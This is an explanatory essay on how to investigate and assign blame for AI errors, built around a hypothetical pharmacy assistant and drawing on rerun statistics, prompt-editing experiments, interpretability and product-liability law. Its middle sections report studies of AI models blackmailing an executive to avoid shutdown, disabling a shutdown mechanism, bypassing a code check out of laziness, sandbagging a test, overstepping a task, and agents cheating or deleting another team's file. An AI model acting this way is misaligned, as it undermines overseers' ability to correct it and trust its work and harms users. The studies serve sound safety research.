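On visual tasks, newer models often repeat the same error when rerun. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models including GPT-6.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 on reporting objects in images and clicking on the right point. When a model clicked in the wrong place, a second call to the same model landed in the same wrong place 64% to 83% of the time. A retry would therefore have fixed at most 17% to 36% of those errors, and probably fewer, because some of the second clicks that landed elsewhere will also have been wrong. Of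 the objects a model missed in the object-detection tests, it missed between 76% and 99% on every call.

*From Seeing to Reporting* also found that a single failure rate could not describe all the images in a test for any of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. A statistical model that gave each image its own rate fitted the data well. The pharmacy's engineers therefore have to rerun the customer's exact message.

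### Being right every time

Most published scores for AI models count how often a model is right on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also tests how often models are right every time. It has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, arranged in families of four closely related versions. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and in every family they got at least one of four attempts right. When they had to be right across repeated runs and all the versions, they averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

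Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of being right each time will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The prompts were also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, because each family started from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. These percentages therefore don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general. They do show that models can have an ability but not use it reliably, on questions where lucky guessing is unlikely to explain their correct answers.

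The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% for consistency, which means it got at least one answer wrong in nearly 8% of families. Faisal (2026) reports this score in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* but misreads it, saying that the model "fails nearly 8% of the time". On single tries, the top five models were wrong only 2% to 4% of the time. A jury deciding whether a customer was unlucky would need the single-try figure, while a company deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised would care more about the consistency score.

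The test also mixes two sources of inconsistency, since a model might fail because of an unlucky seed or because a variant is harder for it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) looks only at changes of wording. Of the school mathematics problems it had failed, the median model answered 64% correctly under at least one other wording, but only 28% under most other wordings. It also failed 18% of the problems it had originally got right when the wording changed. With enough rewordings to choose from, an expert could make many failures look avoidable and a fair number of successes look like luck. Reruns that change only the seed make this harder, as long as the expert reports all of them.

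Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. That fits the persistent misses in *From Seeing to Reporting*, since longer reasoning won't help much if a model has misread the picture. A pharmacy assistant that reads photographs of labels could therefore make more errors that persist across reruns than one that reads only typed questions.

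### Six errors in two hundred reruns

The pharmacy's engineers now rerun the customer's message 200 times with fresh seeds, and the assistant gives the wrong interval 6 times. The estimated failure rate is 6/200, or 3%. Since 200 runs are only a sample, the true rate may be somewhat higher or lower. A standard formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(*r* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/4*n*<sup>2</sup>)) / (1 + *z*<sup>2</sup>/*n*)

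where *r* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96. With *r* = 0.03 and *n* = 200, it runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The assistant would very probably have answered correctly on another try.

The engineers must leave the original run out of the count. They are rerunning this message because it went wrong, so the original was certain to be a failure, whatever the true rate. It proves only that the rate is above zero. Including it here would change the estimate only from 3% to 3.5%, but the distortion is greater when there are fewer failures or fewer reruns. If all 200 reruns had been correct, counting the original would give a rate of 1 in 201, even if the true rate were one in a million. In the Walters case, two people retried the prompts and the error did not come back. Counting the original would turn no errors in two tries into one in three. Two correct retries are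 very weak evidence anyway, because even a model that fails 78% of the time would produce them 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, 200 correct reruns would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.5%.

A rate of 3% is 3,000 times the assistant's overall frequency of 1 in 100,000. The two figures are compatible because most messages carry almost no risk of this error, and this one is difficult for the model. If all the harmful errors came from messages like it, there would be about 3,300 such conversations a year, and about 100 of them would go wrong.

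The engineers have to rerun the same version of the model that the customer used, with the same instructions and documents, but suppliers retire old versions. They also have to decide where to restart, which can change the result. In a ten-message conversation, they can keep the first nine messages and rerun only the last reply, or they can start again from the beginning. Starting again might show that the assistant usually asks a clarifying question early on, which would have prevented the problem, but then somebody has to invent the customer's response. It is probably best to do both and report the results separately.

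Someone also has to decide which answers are wrong. If 3% of 200 answers are wrong, there are 6 real errors, and an automated judge that marks 2% of correct answers as errors would add about 4 false ones. The answers are short enough that a pharmacist could read all 200.

### What low and high failure rates say about blame

The failure rate alone doesn't measure fault, because it bears on two issues and supports opposite conclusions about them. In the table below, runs are assumed to be independent, with only one possible wrong answer.

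| Failure rate on the message | Chance that one rerun is right | Chance that ten test runs reveal the error | Chance that a majority of three runs is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1% | 0.0003% |
| 3% | 97% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 70% | 97% | 22% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The stronger the evidence that the model could have avoided the error, the better the makers' excuse for not having found it. If the model fails on 0.1% of reruns, it could clearly have done better, since it almost always does, and the customer's lawyer will stress this. But the chain could have tested this very question ten times before launch and still had a 99% chance of seeing no failure. If the model fails on every rerun, the chain can truthfully say that the model, as built, was unable to answer the question. Yet anyone who had typed the question in once and checked the answer would have found the problem.

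Reruns alone can't show whether a failure was excusable or culpable. A rare error may be hard to find, but that difficulty isn't enough to excuse it. An error can also be avoidable without being anyone's fault, since nobody could have known in advance which seeds would produce it.

As the last column shows, a maker can prevent most occurrences of a rare error without having found it, which weakens the excuse for rare errors. Running every conversation three times and taking a majority vote reduces a 3% failure rate to about 0.3%, including on questions that nobody thought to test. This roughly triples the computing bill, and whether the extra expense is worthwhile depends on the harm at stake. But a company that knows its model makes scattered errors, and could afford to vote, can't defend itself by saying it had never seen the one that caused harm.

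Whether a permanent error is excusable also depends on how likely testers were to ask the question that triggers it, because ten test runs reveal nothing if nobody asks it. If the assistant gives the wrong interval for a common painkiller every time, almost any test with real customers' questions would expose the error. If it does the same for a medicine taken with another drug, and only three customers a year ask about that combination, the error could survive years of careful testing, even though the failure rate is 100% in both cases.

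## Changing the input or removing a component to find the cause

Something about the customer's message raises the assistant's failure rate to 3%. To find out what, investigators form a hypothesis, change only the thing it concerns, run the model many times on both the original and changed versions, and compare the failure rates. Rerunning the original message with new random seeds won't reveal the cause, because the words stay the same.

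Suppose the customer abbreviated the medicine's name, and another medicine has the same abbreviation. The engineers spell out the name and change nothing else. If the failure rate drops to almost zero, the abbreviation helped cause the error.

Comparing the original message with an edited version takes more runs than measuring the failure rate did. At a 3% error rate, 30 runs of the original message would have a 40% chance of producing no errors, leaving the engineers with nothing to compare. To reliably detect an edit that halves the rate to 1.5%, they would need about 1,500 runs of each version. Errors that occur in most runs are much easier to trace.

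### An automated investigation

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a system called CHIVE that carries out such investigations automatically. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, such as whether a response misstates a certain number.
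3. **Investigate.** The stronger model runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects new responses, and another model answers the yes/no question for every response.
4. **Verify.** A judge, also a model, scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and CHIVE discards the weak ones.

The yes/no question stays fixed throughout. An investigator who could redefine the error after seeing the results could make almost any edit look successful.

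The main example is an error by Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user asked it to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs. When CHIVE renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 runs. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, as one would expect if the names were the problem.

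Rerunning the model with a new seed would have fixed this error only about 13% of the time, so it looks almost permanent from reruns alone. The edit shows that the same model can work out the range. It also shows that part of the cause lies outside the model, because whoever wrote the script gave the name "max" to a number that isn't the maximum, which might have misled a human reader too.

CHIVE also found causes in the instructions from whoever had set up the system. One model made up a file name because its instructions allowed "NO other text" besides the answer. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Likewise, a pharmacy chain that told its assistant to reply in one sentence might be stopping it from asking about the customer's kidneys.

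An investigation costs $1.90 in fees for the stronger model in the more thorough version and $0.90 in the lighter one, not counting the cost of running the model under investigation. At these prices, a company can't easily argue that tracing a frequent error was too expensive. But CHIVE would have skipped our customer's error, because 3% is far below its 30% threshold.

### Reading the model's internals

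The cause of an output must show up somewhere in the model's calculations. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools for reading those calculations help predict the effect of an edit. The tools translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into something a person can read. Claude Opus 4.8 was given a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

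The tools usually detected both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's descriptions explicitly stated a cause only 0.6% of the time.

Similar tools have helped to uncover habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Those habits often stand out because they involve ideas absent from the prompt, whereas an ordinary error tends to depend on something in the prompt. The negative result covers only errors that a change to the prompt can explain, and only tools that read activations without altering them. Tools that alter activations might do better. Still, an expert witness who infers the cause of an error from such descriptions, without testing the change to the prompt, has weak evidence.

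Asking a model why it failed does not replace these tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own answers, then trained each to predict the same about the other. The outside model predicted the changes just as well, so the researchers found no evidence that a model has inside knowledge of why it behaves as it does.

### Restarting from the middle of the reasoning

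If the assistant writes out its reasoning before it answers, the engineers can keep the reasoning up to a chosen sentence and have the model repeatedly rewrite the rest. Suppose 3% of the continuations are wrong when the model restarts just before the sentence that identifies the medicine, and nearly all are wrong when it restarts just after. The error then almost certainly comes from that sentence.

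Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied this method to a staged scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Reasoning models sometimes respond by blackmailing him. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and resampled the rest of the chain 100 times at every sentence. They measured a sentence's importance as

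importance = *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P*<sub>without</sub> ‖ *P*<sub>with</sub>) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *P*<sub>without</sub>(*a*) log [*P*<sub>without</sub>(*a*) / *P*<sub>with</sub>(*a*)]

Here *a* stands for each possible outcome, such as blackmail or acceptance. *P*<sub>with</sub> is the probability of each outcome when the sentence stays, and *P*<sub>without</sub> is the probability when the model replaces it with something that has a different meaning. If the sentence makes no difference, the result is 0.

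However, a model often comes back to a deleted idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed away, and defined the idea's resilience as the number of attempts this took. They then recalculated the idea's importance using only chains in which it never appeared.

Some of the reasoning chains contained sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which appear to state a motive. It took one to four attempts to remove these sentences, and removing them barely changed the outcome. Their importance scores were about 0.001 to 0.003, and for a yes/no outcome near 50%, a score of 0.003 is a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. The researchers don't treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since a model's written reasoning may not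 match its internal computation.

They also found that handwritten edits can be misleading. Sentences they wrote and inserted to discourage blackmail had little effect on average, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. So if the pharmacy's expert pastes "I should check the leaflet" into the assistant's reasoning and the failure rate doesn't change, checking the leaflet might still have helped. The pasted sentence may have had no effect because it didn't fit the reasoning around it.

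A cause can also affect the reasoning without appearing in it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where the suggested answer was wrong. They picked 40 chains of thought that reached the suggested answer but never mentioned the hint, and copied increasingly long portions of them into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the suggested answer more often as they copied more of a chain, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small steps, so looking for one false sentence could not have revealed the error.

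The main drawback is the cost. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 50 sentences takes 5,000 runs.

### Removing instructions, components and training data

Ablation means removing part of a system to see what it contributed. The easiest part to remove is a line of the instructions. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published a series of offensive posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, and that staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces those lines, which include a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reply "just like a human". The investigation thus traced the posts to instructions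 people had written and released in an update.

Researchers can also look for a responsible component inside the model. Training a model to give wrong answers in one narrow area, such as writing insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in many others. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) compared a model's internal activity before and after such training and found several patterns that correspond to kinds of character. One of them, a "toxic persona", controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the problem. Such an easy repair is relevant to blame only once somebody could have known that the model needed it.

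Ablating training data is harder, because nobody can retrain a large model once for every example it learned from. Researchers instead estimate which examples contributed most to a behaviour, remove those, and retrain once to check. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports a test on OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The model began to comply with some harmful requests during a late stage in which it learned from pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Nobody had planted bad data to cause this.

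Goodfire ranked the pairs by their estimated contribution, then either deleted the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, so that the answer marked as better was now marked as worse. When it repeated the training stage from the same starting point, the harmful behaviour fell significantly. It also repeated the stage with the data unchanged, because retraining with a new seed might have caused some of the improvement.

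*Concept Influence* (2026) also found that small parts of the training data can cause a disproportionate share of unwanted behaviour, and that removing them has predictable effects. It suggests that removing groups of related examples may be more reliable than removing single ones. This makes sense for the pharmacy, because if 400 web pages give the wrong interval for a medicine, deleting any one of them will probably change nothing.

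The customer's lawyer could rarely run such a test, because it requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model, and usually only the supplier has both. By contrast, anyone with access to the assistant can edit a prompt.

### When a test clears a real cause

An edit may change more than the investigator intended. When the pharmacy's engineers spell out the medicine's name, they also make the message longer and more formal, and the model may answer formal messages more carefully. They can check for this by making the message equally formal but keeping the abbreviation.

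Karvonen and colleagues checked their own edits for this problem. They had an agent recreate each edit from a short description, and about 10% of the results didn't hold up. In a separate check, about 10% of edits turned out to have changed more than one thing. A capable model made these edits, and the texts were fairly short, so an expert who edits a long conversation by hand shouldn't expect to do much better.

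Causes can also hide one another. Aditya and Gerson, researchers in the MATS AI safety training programme, studied an invented case in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has to improve an email to investors. The company's files show that its largest client, a security agency in Myanmar, uses its product to monitor ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the model went beyond its task and disclosed this in the email. When the researchers replaced the content that raised ethical concerns, the rate fell to 35%, the largest drop from any single change.

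They then moved the company from Myanmar to Sweden, and repeated this after removing other possible reasons for disclosure.

| What the files contained | Disclosure rate, Myanmar | Disclosure rate, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65% | 59% |
| Several other reasons removed | 18% | 13% |
| Signs that the company was misrepresenting itself removed as well | 19% | 3% |

In the original files, changing the country made no statistically significant difference, so an investigator who stopped there would have wrongly ruled out the country as a cause. The last two rows show why. Changing only the country lowers the disclosure rate from 18% to 13%, and removing only the signs of misrepresentation gives 19%, but doing both gives 3%. Either reason alone was enough to produce most of the remaining disclosures, so each looked nearly irrelevant while the other was present.

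The same thing could happen at the pharmacy. Suppose either the ambiguous abbreviation in the message or an outdated leaflet loaded by the chain is enough to make the assistant give the wrong interval, and the customer's case involved both. The chain's expert replaces the leaflet, finds the same failure rate and concludes that the leaflet was harmless. The supplier's expert could clear the abbreviation in the same way. Both test results would be accurate, but the experts' conclusions together would imply that the error had no cause.

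The remedy is to test combinations, but their number doubles with each suspected cause. Five causes, each present or absent, give 32 versions of the message, or 48,000 runs at 1,500 runs per version. That many runs is feasible for a short question about a medicine, but probably not for an agent that works for hours on each task.

### Did the system know?

A wrong dosing interval looks like a plain mistake. But suppose the chain also uses an AI agent that must check each order for dangerous drug combinations, and the agent marks an order as checked without checking it. People would want to know whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or knowingly ignored them.

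Researchers call this kind of inquiry model forensics. They call a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. They treat a motive as a simple factor that helps predict what a model does across many situations, and "knew" need not imply anything about consciousness.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If an agent deletes important files because it is confused, blocking deletions until a person approves them should be enough. But an agent that is trying to escape oversight may find a way around the block.

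Alarming behaviour has often turned out to have an ordinary explanation. For example, some models working through mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. The behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, disappeared when researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

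*Model Incrimination*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought to form hypotheses, then test them by changing the model's environment. Nobody has an independent record of why a model acted, so the paper relies on agreement between experiments with different weaknesses.

One of its cases concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model. The task was to make a small change to a software library and install an automatic check that blocks any change while the code contains a certain kind of error. The library already had many of these errors, and the model had instructions to fix any that came up. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check instead. Its reasoning often included remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

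The investigators first tested whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. The shortcut rate fell smoothly as they reduced the number of errors to fix, as expected if the model was avoiding work. They also asked the model about the situation from the outside. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did, which is good evidence against a misunderstanding.

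They then asked whether the model took the shortcut knowing that the developer would disapprove. If so, it might try to hide what it had done. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would catch it. The model didn't choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut. They concluded that its laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and they warned that they could easily be wrong. The model might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover them up.

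The finding about laziness may not apply to other models. *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* gave the same kind of task to Qwen-3-Coder-30B, with 100 runs each at 10, 51 and 258 errors to fix. Cheating did not detectably increase with the number of errors, although the experiment could have missed a rise of less than about 19 percentage points. But the way the model gave up did change. Nearly all of the runs that quit with 10 errors had first tried to fix something, while 93% of those that quit with 258 errors had not edited any code.

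The model began genuine repairs in 1 of 100 runs when its instructions said that only a complete solution would count, and in 41 of 100 when they offered partial credit. Only 7 of those last 100 runs mentioned grading in their output. A firm using this agent could therefore have got many more genuine repair attempts by rewriting two sentences of the instructions, but it wouldn't have learned this from the agent's output.

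Neither "mistake" nor "misalignment" clearly describes a model that sees a high error count and stops. *Why do models task game* considers a third possibility, that the model is applying a crude heuristic without working out what the user wants.

### One behaviour, several motives

Even a well-measured behaviour can fit several motives. In the study of the investor email, Aditya and Gerson found that replacing the ethical content reduced disclosure the most. But the model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of runs when the email was for the company's board and in only 11% when it was for its landlords. A concern for people with money at stake would explain that difference, but a general objection to surveillance wouldn't.

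The model's own explanations did not establish the cause, because the motive that seemed most important depended on how the researchers asked. When the model had to justify its changes to the email, it mentioned protecting investors in 100% of the disclosing runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. When the researchers made it rank its motives, it put human rights first.

The same problem led to a public dispute over o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) had reported that o3 sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers in an arithmetic test, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. A document in the test said that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%, and would erase its knowledge of arithmetic. o3 may have underperformed in order to be deployed, or it may have taken the document as a hint that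 the user wanted a low score.

Aditya and Gerson built a similar test and used it mainly to study another model, DeepSeek R1. They designed two changes to remove the confusion without telling the model to do its best. In one, they deleted a sentence about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, lengthened the document and labelled the passage about consequences as being for developers only. In the other, they moved that passage into a record of changes, with a note that the policy still applied but models were not supposed to see it. Both changes eliminated o3's sandbagging as well as R1's. A model trying to get deployed would still have had a reason to score badly, so they took the result as evidence of confusion.

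A researcher who had worked on the earlier paper objected that confusion could not explain all the results. If o3 treated any stated consequence of a high score as a hint to do badly, it should also have underperformed when the consequence was unrelated to deployment, such as losing points or an update to a spreadsheet, but it had not. Those who favored the confusion explanation replied that the original prompt mentioned deployment, so only a threat about deployment would conflict with it and cause confusion. They asked for the same comparison with the mention of deployment removed from the original prompt.

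The critic then produced this evidence, with 200 runs per condition. Across seven versions of the prompt, o3 showed no statistically significant sandbagging for any of four unrelated consequences. In many of the versions that did not mention deployment, o3 still underperformed when the threatened consequences were like the original ones. The other side accepted that this answered their objection and regretted how they had worded their conclusion about o3, a model they had investigated less rigorously than R1.

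They still disagreed about what the two edits had shown. The critic argued that some combination of edits will almost always make a bad behaviour disappear, so this is very weak evidence of innocence. The reply was that both edits had been developed on R1 and then applied to o3 without adjustment, so there had been no search for edits that worked. That is a fair defence against cherry-picking, but an edit can stop a behaviour without revealing the motive for it. A model might give less weight to a passage once it is marked as being for developers, whether it had previously read the passage as a hint or as a threat.

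The critic has the better case on o3, because the new comparison tested the specific confusion the other side had proposed. But the critic claimed only that some of the sandbagging came from a tendency to seek deployment. It remains unclear how much of it did. Outside researchers did not have access to o3's full reasoning, which might not have settled the question anyway. OpenAI describes chains of thought from late in one stage of training that contained such elaborate speculation about tests and rewards that its own researchers struggled to answer questions like "does the model think it is in training?"

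## Whether another model would have avoided the error

The tests so far have kept the customer's model and varied its seed, input or parts. These tests favor a supplier whose model is bad, because the worse it is, the more easily the supplier can argue that the model could not have done better.

On one view, the harm was avoidable if another feasible model would have answered correctly, where "feasible" means that somebody could have built or bought it at the time for an affordable price. This test does not depend on what the original model knew, or on which seeds count as close to the real one. It concerns the decision by somebody at the chain to pick this model and deploy it to customers.

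### The reasonable alternative design

American product law has a similar test. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, a product's design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" exists and leaving it out "renders the product not reasonably safe" (Selbst, *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, 2020). The test weighs costs against benefits, so a safer design doesn't count if it would be ruinously expensive or would spoil the product.

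Some courts require the claimant to show an alternative design, while others treat it as one important factor among several, according to *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024). The paper's main example is a New Jersey case about a driver who died when his BMW hit a utility pole and the pole broke into the passenger compartment. Experts for his side pointed to a gap between the front and rear subframes and to a thin metal floor, and described designs that would have formed a protective cage. The jury awarded just under $7 million. Selbst and colleagues argue that courts could examine machine learning in the same way, with experts testifying about what a developer could have done differently and what it would have cost.

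In the 2020 article, Selbst was more doubtful, at least about self-driving cars. A claimant has to show that the car made a decision its makers should have anticipated and tested for. He thought this would be hard, both conceptually and as a matter of proof. Roadworks, lawbreaking drivers and sudden stops vary each time, so no maker can train a car on every version of them. The legal standard is what the maker could reasonably have known before the crash, even though one more test always looks like a small burden next to a death afterwards. Expecting the maker to have foreseen that exact situation would amount to strict liability. It is also unclear what "working properly" means for a machine whose purpose is to cope with situations nobody has described.

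Nobody can say what a language model's billions of parameters should have been, the way an expert can say how thick a car's floor should have been. The claimant can instead treat the whole model as the replaceable part and offer another model as the alternative design. That makes the proof much easier, since running a second model on the customer's message takes minutes. Claimants have begun to make related arguments. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit over a young man's suicide in which his parents allege that safer designs for ChatGPT were feasible, including safeguards already in use elsewhere.

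The alternative also has to be the same kind of product. Selbst and colleagues take an example from the Restatement, in which someone hurt in a convertible argues that a full-size car would have been safer. A court that follows the Restatement will compare convertibles only with other convertibles. The boundary between kinds of product is open to argument, and it will be for AI too. An assistant that refers every question about medicines to a pharmacist may be a safer version of the chain's assistant, or it may be a referral service, which is a different kind of product.

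### Earlier versions

An earlier version of the same product is the easiest alternative to prove feasible, because the company has already built and sold it. In May 2026 the family of a college student who had died of an overdose sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT at first refused to answer the student's questions about drug use, and that an updated model began answering them in 2024. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

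If an older version of OpenAI's model refused and the updated version answered, OpenAI can hardly argue that refusing was technically impossible. But this is weak evidence that the update caused the change, because the questions and the conversation around them may also have changed. To test this, an expert would have to give both versions the same conversation many times, which is possible only if the company has kept them. If the older version also refused questions that people had good reasons to ask, a court would have to weigh the benefit of answering those questions against the update's risk.

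In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The next month, Cruise recalled the software on its 950 cars and told NHTSA that the update, which came after the crash, would have kept the taxi stopped.

The update proves that Cruise was able to build a car that would not have dragged her, but not that it should have done so by September. A rival's design would be better evidence of that if it had been published before the crash, because it would show that engineers had already considered what a car should do after hitting someone. A company can also copy a rule like "Stay put if a person may be under the car" from a rival's documents, whereas it can't copy the part of a rival's language model that gets a dose right.

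The pharmacy's engineers run the customer's message 200 times through the previous version of their assistant, which they still have. It makes no errors, while the current version made 6 in 200 runs. If the two versions had the same failure rate, all six errors would come from the current version only about one time in 66, so the update probably increased the risk of error on this message. But 0 errors in 200 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. With about 3,300 conversations like this one a year, the previous version could cause up to about 50 errors a year. The engineers would need about 3,000 runs without an error to lower the upper limit on its failure rate to 0.1%.

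Even if the earlier version never fails on this message, it may fail on others. Suppose it makes 150 harmful errors a year across 10 million conversations, against 100 for the current version. The chain would have spared this customer by keeping the earlier version, but it would have had 50 more harmful errors a year. The customer's lawyer has no reason to look for these totals, but a court weighing a design's risks against its benefits needs them.

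### Rivals and retrained models

A competitor's model is more direct evidence against the chain than against the supplier, because the chain could have bought it. The supplier would have had to build a similar model, and may not have had the data or methods to do so.

Models differ enough for the choice between them to matter. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, either by taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job or by crossing a boundary along the way. In one test, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

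| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is the source of several of these figures and notes that the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. That uncertainty is too small to explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. A firm whose agent cheats in most runs therefore can't say that all agents do this, provided the better models were on sale when it chose. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only in November 2026, so it can't be used as evidence against a firm that chose its agent in the spring.

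The averages are much less informative about a single incident. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2. If the harm came from a task like that scenario, switching to this model would have made it certain, despite the good score. The ranking also depends on the kind of failure. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took all the top seven places for not cheating. A buyer who chose a model for its resistance to hidden instructions could have good reason to accept more cheating.

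A third possibility is a model retrained with the same recipe and a new seed. If the retrained model gets the customer's message right, the recipe could produce a model without the error, and the supplier was unlucky with the original. This case is awkward for product law because it is unclear what counts as the product's blueprint. A manufacturing defect, Selbst explains, is a departure from the blueprint, such as a soda bottle that explodes, and the maker is strictly liable for it. If the recipe is the blueprint, an unlucky seed looks like a manufacturing defect. But every customer gets an identical copy of the trained model, which suggests that the trained model is the blueprint. Selbst cites the law professor Mark Geistfeld for the view that bugs are always design defects, because copies of software are generally faithful.

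If the seed counts as part of the design, we still have to ask what reasonable alternative the supplier had. Nobody could have picked the better seed in advance. The supplier could have trained several models and released the best, at several times the cost, but it would have needed a test that revealed the error, and with that test it could have repaired the one model it had.

### Finding a winner after the fact

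Suppose the customer's lawyer tries the message once on each of 20 other models. If each fails half the time, independently of the rest, the chance that all 20 fail is (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. Even if each fails nine times in ten, there is an 88% chance that at least one gets it right. So whether or not the chain chose well, the lawyer can probably tell the court about a model that answered correctly.

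Running the successful model 200 more times helps, but a model can still pass by chance. If 20 alternatives all have a true failure rate of 1.5%, each has about a 5% chance of completing 200 runs without an error, so there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does. The lawyer can then present that one as flawless. The pharmacy's earlier version is better evidence than a flawless model picked from many, because the engineers had an obvious reason to test it and it was the only alternative they tried. If they had tried 20, they would have to disclose that number.

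This test has a deeper problem that no number of reruns can fix. Suppose 20 equally good models each always fail on a different 1% of messages and never on any others. Whenever one causes harm, the other 19 would have avoided it. The test therefore counts every error as avoidable, even though the chain would have had the same number of errors whichever model it chose.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often another model is right when the best one is wrong. He gave 15 models from nine provider families a mix of school mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 92.3% correctly, while at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7%. So for 57% of the questions that the best model got wrong, some other model had the right answer. On a harder set, the best model was wrong on 15% of the questions and all 15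 models were wrong on only 3%, so for four-fifths of the best model's errors, some other model would have avoided the error.

Chen then tested whether anyone could have known in advance which model to ask. He built four routers, which read a question and choose a model to answer it. One gained half a percentage point over always using the best model, well within the margin of error. Two did worse. The last was a language model with a description of every model's strengths, and it sent every question to the best model. The wording of a question gave almost no indication of which model would succeed where the best one failed.

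This seems to me the most important objection to the view. For most of the best model's errors, some feasible model would have avoided the harm, but the chain could have known this only in hindsight. Before the accident, it had no reason to use a different model for this customer. To show that the chain chose badly, a claimant must point to something the chain could have seen at the time, such as a rival model with a lower rate of harmful errors across all questions about medicines.

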